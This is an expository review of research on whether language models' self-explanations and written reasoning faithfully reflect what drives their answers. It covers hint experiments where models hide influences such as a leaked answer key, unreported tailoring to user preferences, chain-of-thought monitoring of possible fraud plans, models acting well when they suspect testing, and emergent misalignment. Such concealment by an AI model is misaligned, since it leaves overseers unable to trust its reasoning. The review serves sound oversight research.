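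For each behaviour, the investigator edited the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and collected 30 new responses to each version. Another model counted how often the behaviour occurred, using a yes-or-no question fixed in advance. The team then turned some of these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped the claims in between. With batches of 30, the difference between two measured rates has a standard error of up to about 13 points, so a change of 50 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The false claims were hard to dismiss because each was a hypothesis the investigator had thought worth testing.

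Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 397 billion, why they had behaved as they did. Five other models then judged the claims, with and without these explanations. The judges did no better with the explanations than with the conversation alone. The researchers don't report what share of the explanations were wrong, because they found they couldn't reliably grade open-ended explanations of messy conversations.

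This result is much worse than the one for tables, and the choice of cases probably explains much of the difference. The investigator looked for surprising behaviour, so its causes were often surprising too. If models mostly explain themselves with reasonable theories about why someone would give such an answer, they should do well on employees and patients and badly on "max" and "min". Nisbett and Wilson drew a similar conclusion about people. The results don't prove that models work this way, but the success of the substitute explanations in the other study also suggests that they do. Neither study estimates how often models' explanations fail in everyday use, since one used artificial classification tasks and the other examined behaviour chosen for being odd.

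### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues then trained the two Qwen models on the results of such experiments, using roughly 40,000 examples for each model. In one version, a model saw its own conversation and a claim about an edit, and judged the claim with a yes or no. Both models became much better at judging new claims, including claims about conversations from a different source, in which an automated tester puts models into risky situations. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it read the same conversations, although Opus is a much stronger model than the smaller Qwen.

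The training also improved the models' answers on a task it had not covered. In this task, a user describes a quarrel, says who they think was at fault and asks for a verdict. The model then has to say whether its verdict would change without the user's opinion. Before training, the smaller model always said yes, so it was right half the time on a balanced set. After training, it said yes in 82 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9 per cent of those where it hadn't, an accuracy of about 87 per cent. The larger model improved far less, going from never saying yes to saying yes in 11 per cent of the cases where the opinion mattered.

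In the other version, the models learned to write full explanations like the investigator's. Weaker readers predicted better with these explanations than without them, but stronger readers did worse. The models had learned to confidently name specific edits that would change their behaviour, but they were often wrong.

To test whether self-prediction used privileged access, the team compared how well the smaller Qwen model and Llama-3.1-8B predicted themselves and each other. One copy of each model trained on 23,944 claims about itself, and a separate copy trained on the same number about the other model. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. The improvement therefore seems to come from general facts about how each model behaves, which anyone with the same data could learn. An earlier study found a self-prediction advantage for the same two models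 on a narrower task. The team suggests that this advantage may be fragile, or that it may appear only after a model has learned the general facts, which takes more data when the behaviours are so varied.

This doesn't directly contradict the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for models' own explanations. Their outsiders had seen only one question and one answer from the model they were explaining, while the outsiders here had studied thousands of responses. An advantage that disappears once the outsider has enough evidence isn't privileged access in the strict sense, but it is still useful in practice because asking the model takes less work than collecting the evidence.

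Another difficulty is that self-prediction training changes the model, while the correct answers describe how the model behaved before training. Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty that kept the smaller model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. This did not improve its predictions, but a developer could use the method to add self-prediction to a finished model with little change to how it treats users.

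In related work from December 2025, OpenAI trained models to confess their faults after a task. Mayne and colleagues cite this work as part of the evidence that fine-tuning can make models describe internal information more accurately. But a confession describes what a model did, such as skipping a step or breaking an instruction, and others can often check that against the record of its work. A model could accurately admit that it took a shortcut and still be wrong about why.

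### The smallest edit that changes the answer

A model can also explain an answer by showing what would have changed it. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open-weight models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families to do this. The models first judged whether a film review was positive or negative, or how one sentence related logically to another. They then had to edit the text as little as possible to change their own answer. Finally, each model judged its edited text from scratch.

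The main score was the flip rate, the share of edits that did change the answer. A model could flip almost any answer by rewriting the whole text, so the study also measured

closeness = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer text).

The third score, overlap, was the share of edits made to words that human annotators had marked as evidence for the correct answer. Suppose a model changes two words in a 20-word review, and the annotators had marked one of them. Measured in words, closeness is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9 and overlap is 1/2.

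Larger models flipped their own answers much more often. The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size, after controlling for task, model family and prompt. Larger models' edits also overlapped more with the human annotations. Closeness was much less strongly related to size.

Kalyvas and colleagues treat a successful flip as evidence that a model can identify what its own decision depends on. This is weak evidence for film reviews, because changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" would probably flip the verdict of most competent models. A model could make that edit using what it knows about reviews, without knowing anything about itself. They didn't test whether one model's edits flip its own answers more often than another's. Without that comparison, larger models may do better just because they understand and edit text better.

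In one version of the prompt, the model had to name the key evidence for its answer before editing that evidence. The edits became smaller and closer to what people had marked, but they changed fewer of its answers. An explanation can therefore become more convincing to people while becoming less accurate about the model.

### Why the measures disagree

Each of these scores measures something different, and a model can do well on any one of them without identifying what caused its answer.

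| Measure | What earns a high score | How to get one without naming the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability gain | A reader predicts more of the model's answers | Correct a mistake that readers tend to make |
| Flip rate | The edited text gets a different answer | Rewrite most of the text |
| Closeness | The edited text is nearly the same as the original | Change one word that doesn't matter |
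| Overlap with human rationales | The edits fall on words that people marked | Pick the words a person would pick |

Measures of an explanation's faithfulness can disagree even when they all assess the model's behaviour rather than human opinion. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace this to three choices: what the explanation claims about the model, which altered inputs count as a test of that claim, and how to combine the results. They studied explanations that score or highlight parts of the input, but evaluating a sentence such as "your clean payment record was the reason" requires the same choices.

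The earlier loan scorecard gives 2 points for no missed payments, 1 for low debt and 1 for a steady job, and approves at 3. An applicant with all three gets 4 points and is approved, and the explanation cites her clean payment record. This explanation passes a test of necessity, because without that record she would have 2 points and be refused, but it fails a test of sufficiency, because the record alone is also worth only 2. Both results are correct, and they conflict only if "the reason" has to mean just a necessary reason or just a sufficient one.

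The choice of comparison matters just as much. American lenders must tell applicants the principal reasons for refusing them credit. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official guidance suggests two ways to find these reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. Suppose an applicant scores 10 for income and 12 for payment history. If the averages for all applicants are 20 and 18, the main reason is income. If the averages for those who just passed are 16 and 24, it is payment history. Both reasons would be accurate, but the applicant would get different advice about what to improve.

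Similar disagreements arise for explanations that language models write. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl et al., 2026) used two published measures of faithfulness to rank models' explanations of their own answers. The two measures could give substantially different rankings, so the explanations the team selected depended on the measure. A claim that a model's explanations are "faithful" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

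### Prediction without the mechanism

An explanation may predict a model's behaviour well and still be wrong about how the model works. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the one when adding is consistent with every correct answer it gives, so only its wrong answers could show that the claim is false.

A behavioural test can therefore distinguish between two explanations only if it includes cases where they lead to different answers. Mayne and colleagues drew their counterfactuals from real records, which may lack the cases that would expose a false explanation, as may the lender's 1,000 past applications in the earlier example. Invented cases can fill the gap, but some may describe situations that could never occur.

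Predictors can also succeed without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of separate text classifiers. Given only the task and the names of the possible answers, the predictors were right more than 70 per cent of the time on several datasets. They seem largely to have done the task themselves, and explanations added little. When the team replaced the names with labels such as "Class_1", the highest-scoring "explanation" simply revealed which name each label stood for. Simulatability gain subtracts the accuracy achieved without the explanation, which corrects for predictors doing the task themselves but not for explanations that score well by revealing what the labels mean. Mayne and colleagues avoid the simplest form of this second problem because their predictors are given the model's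 original answer from the start.

An applicant who wants to know whether paying off her debts would help needs only a correct prediction, and the lender could get one more reliably by running the altered application through the model. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that explanations would be most valuable where nobody can run the experiment, for example when checking whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested and didn't say so. In such cases, a good record of predicting loan decisions or medical answers is weak evidence that the explanation is true.

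## Whether written reasoning records how the answer was reached

The models in the previous section mostly explained answers they had already given. Many current language models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers train "reasoning models" such as DeepSeek-R1 to do this at length. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and it can look like a record of how the model decided. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built chains of thought into their models or datasets also treated them as a way to make models interpretable.

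There is some basis for this. A model that explains a loan refusal afterwards can't change the refusal. If it reasons first, each new token depends on what it has written so far, so the sentence "the applicant missed a payment" can help to bring the refusal about. In symbols, the model M draws a reasoning text c from the question x, and then draws the answer y from both:

c ~ M(· | x),  y ~ M(· | x, c).

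But y also depends directly on x. The model can attend to the application again while it writes the verdict, and may reach that verdict without using c. Whether the model uses the text is therefore a separate question from whether the text is complete. A model might rely on every sentence it wrote but leave out that the applicant's address counted against her, or it might list every factor that mattered in a text that had no effect on the answer.

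### Errors planted in the reasoning

One way to test whether a model uses its written reasoning is to corrupt the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) started with questions that the model Gemma-2-9B-IT had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They altered one step, for example by changing a 2 to a 7, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. If the model still reached the right answer, the altered step had not determined it.

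The planted error led to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of continuations on school arithmetic problems, 22.3 per cent on exam questions from many subjects, and 40.9 per cent on hard reasoning tasks. The model's ordinary accuracy on the three sets was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 per cent, so the written reasoning seemed to matter more on tasks that were harder for the model. However, the type of error also differed, since the arithmetic problems had altered numbers and the other sets had altered statements. In a matched test, altered statements led to wrong answers in 6.5 per cent of the school problems, and altered numbers did so in 64.5 per cent of harder arithmetic problems. Difficulty therefore seems to matter much more than the type of error.

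Jia and Mu found the same pattern in a Llama model, and a weaker one in a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, which carried fewer errors through to the answer. All three models are small by current standards. Recovering from a planted error doesn't prove that a model ignores its reasoning, since a model that read its reasoning carefully would notice the mistake. On the school problems, though, Gemma pointed out the error in only 1.6 per cent of cases and gave the right answer without mentioning the error in 94.5 per cent.

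*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) proposes a measure that doesn't require a planted error. It identifies which earlier steps each step needs in order to follow logically, then estimates how much the model's predictions depend on those steps and how much on others. The unfaithful share is D₁/D, where D is all the information that earlier steps provide about later ones and D₁ is the part that goes beyond this logical support. If D is 2 bits and D₁ is 0.5 bits, the share is 0.25. On mathematical and multi-step factual questions, the model tended to be less certain of answers with more unfaithful reasoning, but those answers were not reliably wrong. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning behind it is faithful. The measure takes the question as given, so it isn't designed to catch a model that relies on something in the question without mentioning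 it.

### Hints planted in the question

To catch omissions of that kind, a researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch. The researcher then reads the reasoning and calculates

acknowledgment rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers.

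Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, and found that models rarely mentioned the features that had influenced their answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mentioned hints more often than ordinary models did. But when Anthropic tested two reasoning models in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

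Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended Anthropic's experiment to 12 open-weight reasoning models in March 2026. Each model answered 498 questions, 300 from a broad exam benchmark and 198 from a graduate-level science test, once without a hint and once with each of six hints. That made 41,832 runs. In 10,276 of them a written hint had changed the answer, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged it. The rates ran from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with 69.7 per cent overall. They also varied a good deal with the hint:

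| What the hint claimed | Switched answers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

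Young suggests that training may encourage models to discuss rule-breaking openly, whereas admitting that they deferred to an expert or to an earlier answer conflicts with their training to reason independently. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. The wording of the hints may also account for some of the difference, since the hint about the stolen answer key told the model to use the information.

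Each condition ran only once, so some answers may also have changed by chance, and a model whose answer changed for an unrelated reason would be right not to mention the hint. The sixth hint, which contained no text and only moved the target option to first place, changed 186 answers, which gives a rough idea of how often this happens. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row were also accidental, and the model acknowledged the hint in none of them, the true rate for that row would be about 50 per cent instead of 35.5, still well below the rates for the grader and the stolen key.

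Model size explained very little of the difference in scores. QwQ and OLMo-3.1 both have 32 billion parameters, but they scored 56.3 and 81.0 per cent. Young concludes that training matters more than size. This is plausible, but the 12 models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show which part of their training is responsible.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this study, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. The hints were more explicit than in Anthropic's study, the model may have changed between the two, and the studies used different criteria for what counted as an acknowledgment.

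### What counts as an acknowledgment

The criteria alone can make a large difference. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for 38 text patterns, such as references to a professor's suggestion, found acknowledgments in 74.4 per cent of cases. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases where the search found none raised the figure to 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the only judge, found acknowledgments in 69.7 per cent.

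The disagreement was greatest for the professor hint, where the search with the panel found acknowledgments in 97.3 per cent of cases and Sonnet in 53.9. Typically, a model would write that the professor had suggested B, analyse the chemistry, and conclude that the answer was also B. The search counts this because it mentions the professor. Sonnet had to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, and the text presents the analysis as independent. Young considers both readings defensible. A person checking the model's work can learn from the text that the model had seen the professor's opinion, which is enough to raise suspicion. But the text is misleading about the opinion's effect, because the model had chosen a different option without it.

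The choice of judge also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 with the panel and seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. No humans labelled the cases, so the study can't show which method comes closest to human judgement. An acknowledgment rate therefore means little without the judge's instructions, and rates from studies with different judges aren't comparable.

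### Reasoning text and final answers

Companies with closed models usually hide the raw reasoning, so users see only the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the answers separately for keywords connected with each hint, in 10,506 cases from the same experiment. In 55.4 per cent of cases, keywords appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32.4 per cent, in neither in 11.8 per cent, and only in the answer in 0.5 per cent. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, an extreme case, 93.0 per cent of the reasoning texts contained a keyword, but none of the 819 answers did.

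The keyword search probably overstates how often the reasoning contains an acknowledgment of the hint. Its keywords included "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which could easily appear in a long text for other reasons. For the hint about an earlier conversation, at least 72 per cent of the reasoning texts contained a keyword, but Sonnet found a real acknowledgment in only 35.5 per cent. Leaving a hint out of the answer isn't necessarily concealment, since the models were asked to select an option, not to explain their choice. Young hypothesises that models learn to leave hints out because training rewards only the final answer. A lender who kept only the model's decision would lose most of the evidence about what influenced it.

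### Preferences in emails and notes

An assistant that searches a user's files may pick up cues from places other than the question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 15 open-weight models, including GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.6 and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro. The questions asked for an opinion, for example on a county board's vote about resettling refugees. The cue was evidence of the user's leanings, which the model either read in a summary or had to infer from raw emails, notes or browsing history. The same material appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output.

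To count as acknowledgment, the reasoning had to state a decision to fit the answer to the preference, so a passing mention was not enough. If F is the share of answers that follow the preference, and V is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision, then

unreported tailoring = F × (1 − V).

When half the answers follow the preference and 60 per cent of those state the decision, unreported tailoring is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

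All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than from a user message, and less often when they had to infer it. The difference between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. A second judge gave every model a higher rate but found the same two patterns, so the patterns are more trustworthy than the rates. Gema and colleagues also instructed the models to credit each source and state how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap in unreported tailoring between tools and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unreported tailoring became more common for user messages.

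### Incomplete reasoning and false reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint experiments count incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A network does many things in parallel, and any readable account has to leave most of them out. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80 per cent of the reasoning texts accompanying switched answers did not mention the hint. But when they replaced some of these texts with three dots, the answer often changed, in roughly 20 to 40 per cent of cases for one model with the professor hint. So the model was using at least some of the texts that counted as unfaithful in the hint test.

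They also separated the two ways a hint can affect an answer. The direct effect is how much the answer changes when the hint is added but the reasoning is kept the same. The indirect effect is how much the answer changes when the hint is left out but the reasoning is replaced with what the model would have written with the hint. Some of the influence of unmentioned hints was indirect. For instance, a hint can lead a model to write down only the facts that favour one option, and those facts then lead it to choose that option. Such reasoning is a cause of the answer, but a reader would not learn from it why it was one-sided.

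Their third argument is that models often do mention the hint if they get more attempts. If a model follows the hint in n samples and mentions it in c of them, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen samples mentions it is

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With n = 20 and c = 4, this is 0.2 for one sample and about 0.72 for five. For the professor hint, a small Gemma model came close to 0.9 with 16 samples, while two Llama models stayed below 0.5. For hints in metadata or in visual markers, extra samples made little difference.

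This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that mentioned the hint in just 13 per cent of its attempts would also have about a 0.9 chance of mentioning it at least once in 16, and a user normally sees only one attempt. The broader distinction is sound, but an explanation that leaves out the hint that changed the answer still seriously fails anyone who wants to know what caused the answer, even if every sentence in the explanation is true.

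A model's tendency to use a hint also seems partly separate from its tendency to mention it. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen and Cox (2026) steered three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters towards more faithful reasoning. The models then followed hints about as often as before but acknowledged more of the hints they followed.

Reasoning can be unfaithful in ways other than omission, and without a planted hint. Karvonen and colleagues cite work in which leading models gave reasoned answers of "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. At least one of those arguments must be flawed, but the contradiction doesn't show what produced the answers.

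### When a task requires written reasoning

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that reasoning text can be informative even when it isn't fully faithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites METR's work and a paper by Emmons and colleagues for the observation that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model can easily follow a professor's hint without mentioning it in its reasoning, but planning a complicated fraud may be too hard to do without writing out the steps. On this view, a low acknowledgment rate for hints is weak evidence of whether a monitor would notice the fraud.

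Jia and Mu's results support the premise, since planted errors affected the answer more on harder tasks. The monitoring test by Gema and colleagues is also consistent with the premise. GPT-5.6-Luna looked for answers tailored to the user's preferences, with and without the reasoning text. Its score was the chance that it would rate a tailored answer above an untailored one, where guessing gives 0.5. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 with the reasoning, but the reasoning added at most 0.02 and made no clearly detectable difference when the preference came from a tool. Tailoring an opinion is easy, so if METR's argument is right, we would not expect the text to help much here.

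The argument has limits even for difficult tasks. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that a model that relies on its written reasoning may also use reasoning that it doesn't write down. For example, it might need to write out the steps of a calculation, but not its reason for choosing that calculation. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that models follow instructions about their reasoning text far less well than instructions about their answers, so deliberate concealment may be harder.

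The reasoning a model needs to write down also changes as models improve. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) used a custom tool to get GPT-6 Astra to write out intermediate reasoning, and found that it worked through elementary steps internally and wrote down only the crucial ones. Its hidden reasoning may differ from what it wrote out, although on open models, where the researchers could compare the two, reasoning obtained this way performed as well as the models' own. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes tracking two scores, one for whether people can follow the written reasoning and one for whether it contains all the reasoning the answer required. A fall in the second score would be an early warning that a model had begun to omit written steps that its predecessors needed.

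## What models know of their own preferences and tendencies

A lender could ask the model how heavily it weighs missed payments in general, rather than why it refused one applicant. The answer describes a tendency that shows up over many decisions. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) uses the term "trait introspection" for reporting learned tendencies and "state introspection" for describing current internal states. Traits are easier than states to report without looking inward. People can know they are careful with money because they remember past purchases or because someone told them so, and a model may likewise have learned a correct description of itself.

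### Random preferences

A model that says it prefers quiet apartments may just be repeating what most people prefer. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by giving models preferences at random. They invented 100 decision-makers, each of whom chose between options of one kind. Macbeth chose condos, for example, and Thor chose refrigerators. Every option had five attributes, and each decision-maker had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them. The decision-maker always chose the option with the higher score,

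score = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅,

where oᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, rescaled to the range of that attribute, and ωᵢ is the weight.

In one of the prompts, Jason Bourne has two central vacuum systems to choose from. The options below are from that prompt, but the weights and ranges are invented to show the calculation.

| Attribute | Option A | Option B | A minus B, as a share of the range | Weight | Contribution |
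|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction (air watts) | 597 | 926 | −0.47 | +40 | −18.8 |
| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | +0.10 | −80 | −8.0 |
| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | +0.40 | +70 | +28.0 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | +0.35 | −20 | −7.0 |
| Filtration (per cent) | 97 | 95 | +0.20 | +10 | +2.0 |

The contributions add up to −3.8, so Bourne chooses B. The training example contains only the two options and the letter B, and the weights never appear in the training text. One choice reveals very little about the weights, but the team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on 50 choices for each decision-maker.

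Each model then made 5,000 new choices, from which the team estimated the weights it was actually using. These correlated with the target weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini. In fresh conversations, the team showed the models more pairs of options and asked how heavily they had weighed each attribute. It didn't ask which option they preferred, so the models couldn't work out their preferences from choices they had just written down. The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. Squaring these figures shows that the reported weights accounted for about 29 and 25 per cent of the variation in the actual ones.

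As a control, the team asked the original models, which hadn't learned the preferences, the same questions. These models' reports were almost unrelated to the weights the trained models used (.10 and −.01), so general knowledge of what shoppers like explains very little of the result.

Further training made the reports more accurate. The models were trained on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested on the other half, where the correlations rose to .74 and .75. Reports also improved for 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had trained into the models, from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. This shows that the training carried over to preferences the models already had, but it is weaker evidence of privileged access, since an outsider might also guess the characters' preferences. The highest correlation researchers have found in people is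 about .80.

Plunkett and colleagues note that the training may, as a side effect, have given the models a disposition to state the right weights without any "looking inward", and they don't claim that the models introspected. This would be the causal bypassing described earlier. It is easy to imagine here because the preferences belong to characters, and the model could store "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" much as it stores facts about Macbeth from the play. Such a fact would still help someone predict the model's choices, but it could become out of date if something later changed the choices without changing the fact.

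### Habits that models can name

Plunkett and colleagues adapted their method from Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models to have broader habits and found that the models could describe those habits. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open models. In one, a model learned from examples to prefer a gamble to a smaller but guaranteed reward. In another, it learned to write code with security flaws. In the third, it learned to play a game in which it had to get the other player to say a secret word, such as "ring", without saying the word first.

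Betley and colleagues trained models on examples that showed a behaviour without describing it. They then asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" or asked the model to rate the security of its code from 0 to 100. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), one model nonetheless stated, "The code I write is insecure".

Bozoukov and colleagues tested how small a change could produce this effect. They trained only a small added component, or adapter, on one weight matrix in one layer. The adapter was the simplest possible kind, and everything it added to the activations lay along a single direction. This produced the effect, with answers that matched the model's training 100 per cent of the time for risk, 85 per cent for insecure code, and 66 and 56 per cent for two secret words. Much larger adapters spread over all the layers scored 100, 82, 72 and 68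 per cent. Steering the original model with one fixed vector worked about as well as the small adapter.

The vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, so the experiment gives no sign of a general mechanism for self-description. One possible simple explanation is that the risk vector makes everything to do with risk more likely, so the model both accepts gambles and answers "risk" when asked what it prefers. The habit and the report would then have the same cause, and the model wouldn't need to represent itself as a risk-taker. Researchers could test this by asking the steered model what a cautious stranger prefers. If it still answered "risk", we could learn little from its answer about itself.

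In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) studied whether models recognize their own harmfulness, a tendency that matters more for safety. Training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it harmful in general, which is called emergent misalignment. The team trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They measured harmfulness by scoring the worst of ten replies to each of 320 provocative prompts, and asked the models to rate themselves on scales such as good to evil. Both measures ran from 0 to 1. The trivia models' average harmfulness was 0.71, compared with about 0.07 before training, and their average self-rating was 0.62. Across 15 original, harmful and retrained models, self-ratings and measured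 harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79.

However, when the team retrained the trivia models on correct answers, self-rated harmfulness fell to 0.14 while measured harmfulness fell only to 0.43. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have greatly overestimated how well the retraining worked. The earlier rise in self-ratings is also hard to interpret, because a model that has learned to give bad answers may also give a bad answer to "are you good or evil?"

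Training a behaviour can make a model worse at reporting it. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning a model to leave certain ingredients out of dishes raised its compliance from 4 to 90 per cent, but its score for stating these constraints when asked fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The model still had some access to the information, since its own reports predicted which ingredients it would avoid better than a probe did, but it couldn't list the constraints on request. Plunkett and colleagues may have got better results partly because their question named all five attributes, so the model only had to supply the numbers.

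### Predicting one's own answers

None of these experiments compares a model's knowledge of itself with what an outsider could learn. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced the self-versus-other test that later researchers adopted. They asked models to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts, for example what the second character would be, or whether they would favour the option that brings more wealth. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The team then gave each model the actual prompt in a separate conversation and checked its prediction against the response.

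Without training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The team therefore trained each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same examples, and tested how well both predicted the first model's behaviour on new kinds of prompt. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o, so the gap doesn't just reflect general skill. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama stopped improving meaningfully after about 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

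In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour, but didn't train it to predict the new behaviour. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent. This counts against the idea that the model had only memorised a description of itself, although the training could have changed that description along with the behaviour.

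The team's proposed explanation is self-simulation. Asked for the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount", a model could internally work out that it would say "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". This would also explain why the models failed to predict the main character of a story they would write or the sentiment of a film review, because a model can't compute a whole story before writing its first word. The models also had no advantage on a more practical question, whether they would change their answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 per cent.

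In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) set out to remove a weakness in this comparison. A model's statements tend to fit other models that resemble it, and no model resembles it more than itself. Llama may therefore be better than GPT-4o at predicting Llama just because GPT-4o is so different. A fairer comparison would use a very similar model, such as the same model trained again from a different random starting point.

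They used pairs of sentences that differ by a word or so, where one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't. A model's direct preference is

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability the model gives to the sentence. A difference of 3 means that it rates the first sentence about 20 times as likely as the second. The team then asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other, ΔMeta. If model A has privileged access, its ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than it follows the ΔDirect of a near-twin.

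The team tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. All did better than chance on both measures, but even within a single model the correlation between the two never exceeded .25. A model's answers fitted similar models better than dissimilar ones, and after the team controlled for similarity, the answers fitted the model itself no better than other models. The same was true when models had to choose the more likely next word, even in random strings of words, where general knowledge of English couldn't give them the right answer.

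This result shows that Binder and colleagues' main comparison could have overstated the role of self-access, but it doesn't refute their work, since their models also predicted themselves poorly before training. Song and colleagues also suggest that ordinary training text may already link insecure code with descriptions of dangerous code, which could explain Betley and colleagues' finding. Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, and thinks they benefit from access to their own learned abstractions, but he doesn't think the experiments show that models are explicitly aware of how they process information. The evidence on privileged access remains mixed. Karvonen and colleagues found none in their own test, but they cite Li and colleagues (2026), who found it in experiments with hints.

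### A benchmark for self-prediction

Naphade and colleagues are more confident. In March 2026, they released Introspect-Bench, a set of four tasks, and concluded that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies. In one task, the model has to predict a word in its next reply, and in another, its eventual decision in an ethical dilemma. In the third, the model sees one of its replies and has to pick out which of several paraphrased questions produced it. In the fourth, it writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

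Overall, models did better on themselves than on others, but the published scores suggest that the advantage comes from the first two tasks. The right-hand column shows the average of the ten models' listed scores.

| Task | Self-prediction | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a word in the reply | 54.6% | 52.3% |
| Predict the decision in a dilemma | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Identify the original question | 39.1% | 43.4% |
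| Guess the secret word from clues | 94.4% | 95.3% |

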